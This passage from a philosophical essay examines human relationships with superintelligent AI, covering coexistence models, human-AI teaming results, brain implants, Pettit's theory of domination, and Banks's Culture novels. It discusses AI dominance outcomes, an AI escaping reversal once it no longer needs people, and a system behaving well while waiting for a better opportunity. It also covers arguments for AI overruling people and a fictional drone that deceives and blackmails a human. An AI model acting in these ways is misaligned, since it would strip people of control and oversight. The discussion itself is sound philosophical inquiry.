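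Chakraborty turns this into a mathematical model and runs it from 1,225 starting points. People and AI end up coexisting well in 52.5 per cent of them, AI dominates in 40.5 per cent, and both sides get stuck with little benefit in the rest. AI mostly dominates when it starts out more developed. Removing governance cuts the score for coexistence from 0.99 to 0.32, and too much governance cuts it to 0.35 by suppressing useful AI.

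Chakraborty offers these numbers as illustrations, not measurements. The accompanying proof gives conditions under which society settles into a single stable state, but any such state counts as a "coexistence equilibrium", even one in which people do badly. The framework also depends on AI needing people for energy, maintenance and permission to operate. Its principles are sensible for today's systems, which have these needs. An AI that no longer had them would have less reason to accept being reversed.

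### Whether people still add anything

Chess players have already tried the kind of partnership Licklider described. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, and both could consult a computer during the match. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

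People could still contribute by directing the computers. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because they were better at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust.

That advantage has nearly gone. Engines are now so strong that a person who overrules one mid-game is usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, almost all games now end in draws. People may still contribute a little, since a small contribution wouldn't show in the results if perfect play leads to a draw anyway. But two amateurs could no longer expect to win a tournament by managing their computers well.

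In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better by itself, the person or the AI.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Teams outperformed people alone by about 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but did about 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. Teams did better at creating things than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results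 concerned creative tasks.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they can't show how well people work with the AI of 2026. They do suggest what happens as AI improves, and arithmetic explains part of it. Suppose a woman reviews an AI's yes-or-no decisions, catching 80 per cent of its mistakes and wrongly overruling 1 per cent of its correct decisions.

| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes in 1,000 decisions | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she introduces | Accuracy together |
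|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 9 | 97.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 8 | about 10 | 98.8% |

She is equally good at her job in both cases, but she prevents most of the errors with the weaker AI and makes the result slightly worse with the stronger one. She could avoid making it worse by overruling the AI only when she is very sure, but then she would also correct fewer mistakes.

People still had something to add to research in mid-2026, when the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at recognising that an approach had failed. Recognising this is close to the job Licklider reserved for people. Someone who told the agent after five hours to try another method might have greatly improved its paper, but the experiment didn't test this. Nobody knows how long people will keep their advantage in recognising failed approaches.

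If people eventually add nothing to the work, they are no longer partners in it. They might still choose its purpose, as a diner chooses a dish without helping to cook it. The AI would then be their servant, with the problems that arrangement brings. If they didn't choose the purpose either, they would depend on the AI's care or on law.

### Joining the brain to a machine

People might keep up with AI by becoming partly artificial, which is one reason Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink. In January 2024, surgeons placed its 1,024-electrode device in the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. He was soon playing online chess by thinking about moving the cursor. The implant restored his ability to move the pieces but did not make him better at choosing moves.

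Other implants also restore lost abilities. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text. It got 97.5 per cent of words right, at about 32 words a minute in conversation, roughly a fifth of normal speaking speed. Cochlear implants, which send signals to the brain rather than from it, have given more than a million people some hearing. None of these devices has made a healthy person reason better.

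More electrodes would help, but the connection isn't the only bottleneck. Licklider had already described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices". In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, while people's actions, from typing to playing video games, express only about ten. The estimate leaves out brain activity that doesn't show in behaviour, but it suggests that people are slow mainly because of how the brain handles information, which a faster connection wouldn't change. Bostrom made much the same objection in his book, arguing that the eyes already deliver far more than anyone can think about, so sending a library straight into the brain wouldn't make a person understand it.

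Supporters of merger can reply that the artificial part should do some of the thinking, instead of just passing information to the brain. That would be Deutsch's way of extending human understanding, and it could happen gradually. Suppose a woman's artificial part does as much thinking as her brain at first and doubles its capacity every two years. After twenty years, it does 1,024 times as much thinking as her brain, which contributes about 0.1 per cent of the total, even though she never handed over control on any particular day.

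One objection to merging with a superintelligent AI is that the merged mind would be an AI with a small human component. However, doing most of the processing wouldn't necessarily put the AI in charge. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people don't think of it as controlling their lives. The artificial part could serve a person in a similar way, but unlike the cerebellum, it could also compare careers and draft arguments. If it chose which options came to mind and how attractive they seemed, it could settle most of the person's decisions while they felt that they were making them. The person would be safe only if the artificial part was aligned with them, so the alignment problem would remain, but within their own mind.

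A person whose brain is connected to an AI could insist that her brain approve everything important, but that would slow her down. If 1 per cent of the work has to pass through her brain, she can finish it at most 100 times as fast as she could alone, however fast the artificial part is. An AI without a brain attached doesn't have this limit. To keep up with it, she would have to rely less on her brain, and then less of the thinking would be hers.

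Ending the arrangement would also become harder. Surgeons could take out Arbaugh's implant and leave his mind as it was. But if most of a woman's memories and plans were in the artificial part of her mind, removing it could be like removing most of her brain, and a company that could switch it off would have enormous power over her.

### The gap that each relationship assumes

LeCun's proposal for an AI servant is supposed to work however far AI surpasses people, because it relies on the AI's goals rather than on people's ability to restrain it. People therefore have to get those goals right before AI surpasses them, or notice a mistake while they can still correct it. People can correct Russell's machine later, but only while they have information about their own wishes that the machine lacks and can report it reliably. Suleyman's proposal allows AI to be far more capable than people in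 medicine or energy, as long as people stay ahead in most other things.

A partnership works only if people still do something useful better than AI, or at least catch more of its mistakes than they introduce themselves. Mutual alignment requires people to judge arguments about values from an AI that argues much better than they do. Chakraborty's framework can work despite a large gap in ability, as long as people can still reverse what the AI does. Merging with AI would close the gap only if the brain could keep up with whatever people attached to it, but at ten bits a second the brain would be the slowest part.

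## What well-treated dependents would still lack

Suppose superintelligent AI treats people well. A woman born in 2090 has a good house, excellent doctors and plenty to do. AI systems run the farms, the power grid and the courts, and none of them has ever stopped her from doing what she wanted. She couldn't feed herself without them, though she has never had to do without them. She might still lack control over her own life, equal standing, or anything worth achieving.

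### The slave with a kind master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and lets him do as he likes. Pettit argues, as Roman writers did, that the slave is still unfree because he acts only with the master's permission. In Prospect's *Just freedom*, he said that you can't be free while you live under another person's power, "even if that other person is really nice to you."

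Even well-treated dependents would live under what Pettit calls domination, meaning that someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. He compares it to a corridor in which every door is open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about the government but chooses not to. Interfering can mean removing an option, penalizing it, or misleading someone about it. A superintelligence could do all of these, and people might never notice that it had misled them.

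Whether people are dominated doesn't depend on how they feel. Under Pettit's eyeball test, free people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A timid man who has no such reason is still free. But people under someone else's power are unfree even if they never realise it, so the woman born in 2090 could be content all her life and still be unfree.

Domination is also different from dependence. A farmer who grows all his own food depends on nobody for it, but if the local lord can burn his field and go unpunished, the lord dominates him. A household in a city depends on water engineers, but they don't dominate it, because an engineer who cut off its supply out of spite would lose her job and might go to prison. So people can object to domination without wanting to be self-sufficient, which hardly anyone is.

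### What makes dependence acceptable

Most people accept that patients depend on doctors, infants on parents and citizens on engineers. They accept these for different reasons.

| Dependent | Can leave | Can choose another provider | Who can punish abuse | Will become independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult patient | Usually | Usually | Courts and regulators | Often |
| Infant | No | No | Courts, alerted by relatives and neighbours | Yes, on growing up |
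| Citizen who relies on water engineers | Only by moving house | Rarely | Courts and voters | No |

An infant can't leave, and most citizens will never learn to run a waterworks, but in both cases somebody other than the provider can punish abuse. Outside punishment also helps answer an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) attributes to the philosopher Marilyn Friedman and others. They object that Pettit's theory counts every carer as dominating the person they care for, since even a nurse who would never harm her patient could infect his wound. One reply is that laws against abuse reduce domination by making abuse risky, although it stays physically possible. Pettit accepts that where there is no law, loving parents dominate their children just as cruel ones do.

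These conditions would be harder to meet with a superintelligence. People who wanted to leave would need land and equipment to live without it, and it could still reach them afterwards, so they would have left only with its permission. Rival systems would offer more protection. If several competed for her business, the woman could drop one that treated her badly, as patients do with doctors. This would help little if the systems were all copies of one model or agreed with each other on how to treat people.

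People can punish abuse only if they can recognise it and are strong enough to act. They might be able to do neither when they can't follow the AI's reasoning and have lost their leverage over it. Other AI systems could do both for them, but people would then depend on those systems instead.

Unlike infants, people would not outgrow their dependence on a superintelligence. Citizens don't outgrow their dependence on the engineers who run their water supply either, but those engineers are citizens who drink the same water, and the city could train others if they all resigned. The population as a whole doesn't rely on anyone outside it. With a superintelligence, the whole population would rely on something outside it, as a single household relies on the engineers now. People could avoid some of this by keeping enough farmers, engineers and doctors who can manage without AI, even if they do the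 work less well. This would be expensive, like paying for an army in peacetime, but it would give people an alternative if they wanted to stop relying on the AI.

### Whether a reliably good guardian dominates

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He considers and rejects several ways a friendly superintelligence might avoid dominating people.

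- It might interfere only for people's good. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.
- It might ask people what they want and listen to them. Governments do this too, but Sparrow thinks their power is compatible with freedom only because citizens who aren't convinced can stop them, and in the end overthrow them. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.
- It might be certain never to want to harm people. Sparrow answers that it still could if it wanted to.

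The last answer is the least convincing, because it is unclear in what sense an AI that will never act against people still could. Sparrow accepts that people would stay free if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against them. But he doubts that anyone could build such an AI or that it would count as an agent, and he worries that it would be stuck with a mistaken idea of people's interests. Pettit is nearly as strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an inner restraint reduces domination only if it disables the person who has it, as a deep neurosis might.

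Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. An AI might similarly be unable to want to harm people.

The comparison with the slave gives weaker support to the idea that such an AI would dominate anyone, because much of what is terrible about his position comes from the master's limits. Masters die or go bankrupt, and then strangers buy their slaves. The woman would have no reason to fear a guardian that would last indefinitely and could never turn cruel. She could still have reason to defer to it, since all her plans would depend on its tolerance. That is a real loss, though a much smaller one than the slave's.

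The woman would also need some way of knowing that the guardian was like this. Good behaviour so far would be weak evidence, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would behave well too. One sign would be whether it gave up power over people, as a truly kind master would free his slave. A superintelligence couldn't give its intelligence away, but it could let people control its power supply, or help them build independent systems able to stop it. If it refused, it would owe them a good reason.

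Luck imagines that people grow corrupt in luxury and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that can't act against human interests would let them do it, while one that can overrule people would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is better, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them from doing terrible things. He compares this to the position of parents, who need some unsupervised power over their children for family life to be intimate.

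He also argues that if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God doesn't exist, because God could interfere with anybody. He expects many people to find this hard to accept, but some accept it readily. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that.

Luck's arguments show that being dominated might be worth it, not that a good guardian doesn't dominate. He grants that people would lose some freedom, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of guardian. His example justifies only a power to protect others. It gives an AI no reason to overrule a patient who refuses an operation on her own foot, but an AI strong enough to stop a war fleet could easily overrule her.

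### The Culture

The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined such guardians in detail in his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012. The novels describe a civilisation whose people live for centuries without money, disease or compulsory work. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, explains that artificial intelligences called Minds govern the worlds where these people live. The Minds are mostly kind and far more intelligent than people. The novels let us ask what people would still lack if their guardians really were kind, but they are not evidence that anyone could build such guardians, since Banks simply chose to make the Minds that way.

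The Culture meets several of the conditions for acceptable dependence. People can leave, as whole factions have, and anyone who dislikes one Mind can move to a world run by another. In *Excession* (1996), the other Minds shun a ship as punishment for reading people's thoughts without permission. But people depend on the Minds' disapproval to protect them from such ships. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the novel's main plot is "played out over their [the humans'] heads".

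*The Player of Games* (1988) shows how this power can be used. A drone tempts Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, to cheat in a match, then blackmails him into accepting a mission to a distant empire where a complex game decides who rules. The last page reveals that the drone was working for the Culture's secret service all along. By Pettit's definition this is actual interference, because the drone misled Gurgeh and threatened him with a penalty for staying at home. Luck might think the interference was justified, since the mission helps bring down a cruel empire.

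An online essay, *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, concludes that the Minds' control is absolute and that they treat people more like pets than like independent agents. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that laws forbidding Minds to meddle with people would not solve the problem, because he thinks the problem is the Minds themselves. If such a law worked, it would mostly remove Pettit's complaint about domination but not Yudkowsky's complaint, which must therefore be about something else.

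Well-treated dependents might still object to being inferior. In a 2026 paper, Pettit replies to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks people mainly object to being set beneath another person. In Kolodny's sense, someone can be beneath another person by having less influence over third parties, or by getting less respect for no good reason, even if the other person has no power over her. But he restricts this to relationships between natural persons, so on his account an AI couldn't make people its inferiors, although the people who controlled it could make other people their inferiors.

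### Whether greater intellect gives greater standing

A superintelligence might still think that people count for less than it does. In Tenerife, Hinton told his audience that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and so don't consider chickens worthy of rights. His remark suggests that a superintelligence could reason the same way about people.

1. People are justified in giving a chicken's interests very little weight.
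2. What justifies this is that people are far more intelligent than chickens.
3. A superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above chickens.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would be justified in giving people's interests very little weight.

ABC Color reports that Hinton questioned in a panel discussion whether intelligence should determine who deserves more rights, because people may soon no longer be the most intelligent.

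The third premise is doubtful, because people can discuss reasons with an AI, which chickens can't do with people. A worse problem for the argument is that people don't act as if they believed the second premise. A newborn baby can do less than an adult hen by most measures, but hardly anyone thinks the baby's interests matter less.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan suggests a different basis for standing. He asks whether people with greatly improved minds would have a higher moral status than everyone else, and he thinks status works as a threshold. Anyone who can give reasons, respond to them and be answerable to others is a person, and all persons have the same basic standing, however much better some of them reason. People and a superintelligence could both be above the threshold and chickens below it, in which case the conclusion about people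 would not follow, even if people are right about chickens.

Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, replied that there may be a further threshold that people can't describe, just as a chicken couldn't describe personhood. That is possible, but so far it is only a guess. A more immediate problem with a threshold based on giving reasons is that babies and people with severe dementia can't give them either, so they would need some other claim to protection.

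The most common proposal is that moral standing depends on the ability to suffer, or more broadly on having a life that can go well or badly for oneself. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" On this view, a person's broken leg matters as much after a superintelligence exists as before, because it hurts as much. A superintelligence that felt nothing would have no standing of this kind, however intelligent it was.

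The best reply to the argument is that suffering counts however stupid the sufferer is, but this also removes the first premise. Chickens can suffer, and people kill more than 70 billion of them a year, most of those raised for meat at about six weeks old. Anyone who gives a superintelligence this reply will find most of that hard to defend. People would need a much better reason than the price of chicken to crowd hens into sheds. They wouldn't have to treat hens and humans alike, since a hen has no use for a vote and probably has no plans for next year that death would ruin.

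Basing standing on feeling also creates a problem if AI systems can feel. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds might get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. They could need fewer resources to run, live through more experience in a year, or enjoy things more intensely. If a digital mind could enjoy life as much as a person does on one watt, the 100 watts that keep one person alive could support a hundred digital minds. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would then give everything to the digital minds, even if they counted a person's pleasure equally.

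Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and people 0.01 per cent. Total well-being would be about 99.99 per cent of the maximum. If the economy had grown a millionfold, people would share a hundred times the world's current output. The compromise depends on that growth, because after a thousandfold increase the same share would be only a tenth of current output. One can also reject the idea that whoever would enjoy something most is entitled to take it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor even if his organs would save five patients.

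People can also have standing that others don't recognise. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, recalls that Roman law treated slaves as property, and that English law once treated a husband and wife as one person, the husband. Those slaves and wives mattered as much then as the law now recognises, but other people made the law. Chesterman expects that the question may eventually be whether AI systems will recognise people, rather than the reverse. If a superintelligence dominated people, it could be wrong about their standing and they would have no way to correct it.

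### Whether achievements would still be worth having

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if technology could do everything better than they could. If machines only took over paid work, people could exercise, learn and bring up their children instead. But there would be less reason to go running if a pill made people just as fit, and a father might hesitate to comfort his daughter if a robot did it better. Bostrom worries that many leisure activities would lose their point too.

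People already choose to do things that machines could do for them or do better. A helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, but hundreds of people still climb it every year because they want to have climbed to the top, not just to be there. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022, long after engines had overtaken every human player. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Since the obstacles are already unnecessary, a machine that could remove them doesn't spoil the attempt.

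Not everyone finds this comforting. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. Being the best human player wasn't enough for him. He explained that even if he reached that position, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

Chess is also an easy case, because nobody ever needed the moves for anything outside the game. A researcher who has spent thirty years on a disease wants patients to recover, so she should be glad if an AI cures it in an afternoon, but she loses the contribution she hoped to make. She couldn't get it back by continuing her research as a hobby, and it would be monstrous to keep the AI's cure from patients so that she could find her own. Mathematicians are in between, because they can still enjoy understanding a theorem that an AI has proved but can no longer be the first to prove it.

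For some purposes, it matters who does the work. A widow who promised her husband that she would finish building his boat can't keep the promise by ordering a better boat. Bostrom places some hope in such purposes, which come from people's ties to one another and to their traditions. They might be enough for a good life, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to cure a disease or discover something important for everyone.

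An AI could also give people purposes by arranging problems for them to solve. Gurgeh is happier on his mission than he was at home, and by the final match he sees himself as playing for the Culture against a cruel empire. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* argues that the Minds could have built better agents than the humans they use. If so, Gurgeh still played brilliantly, but the Culture could have won without him.
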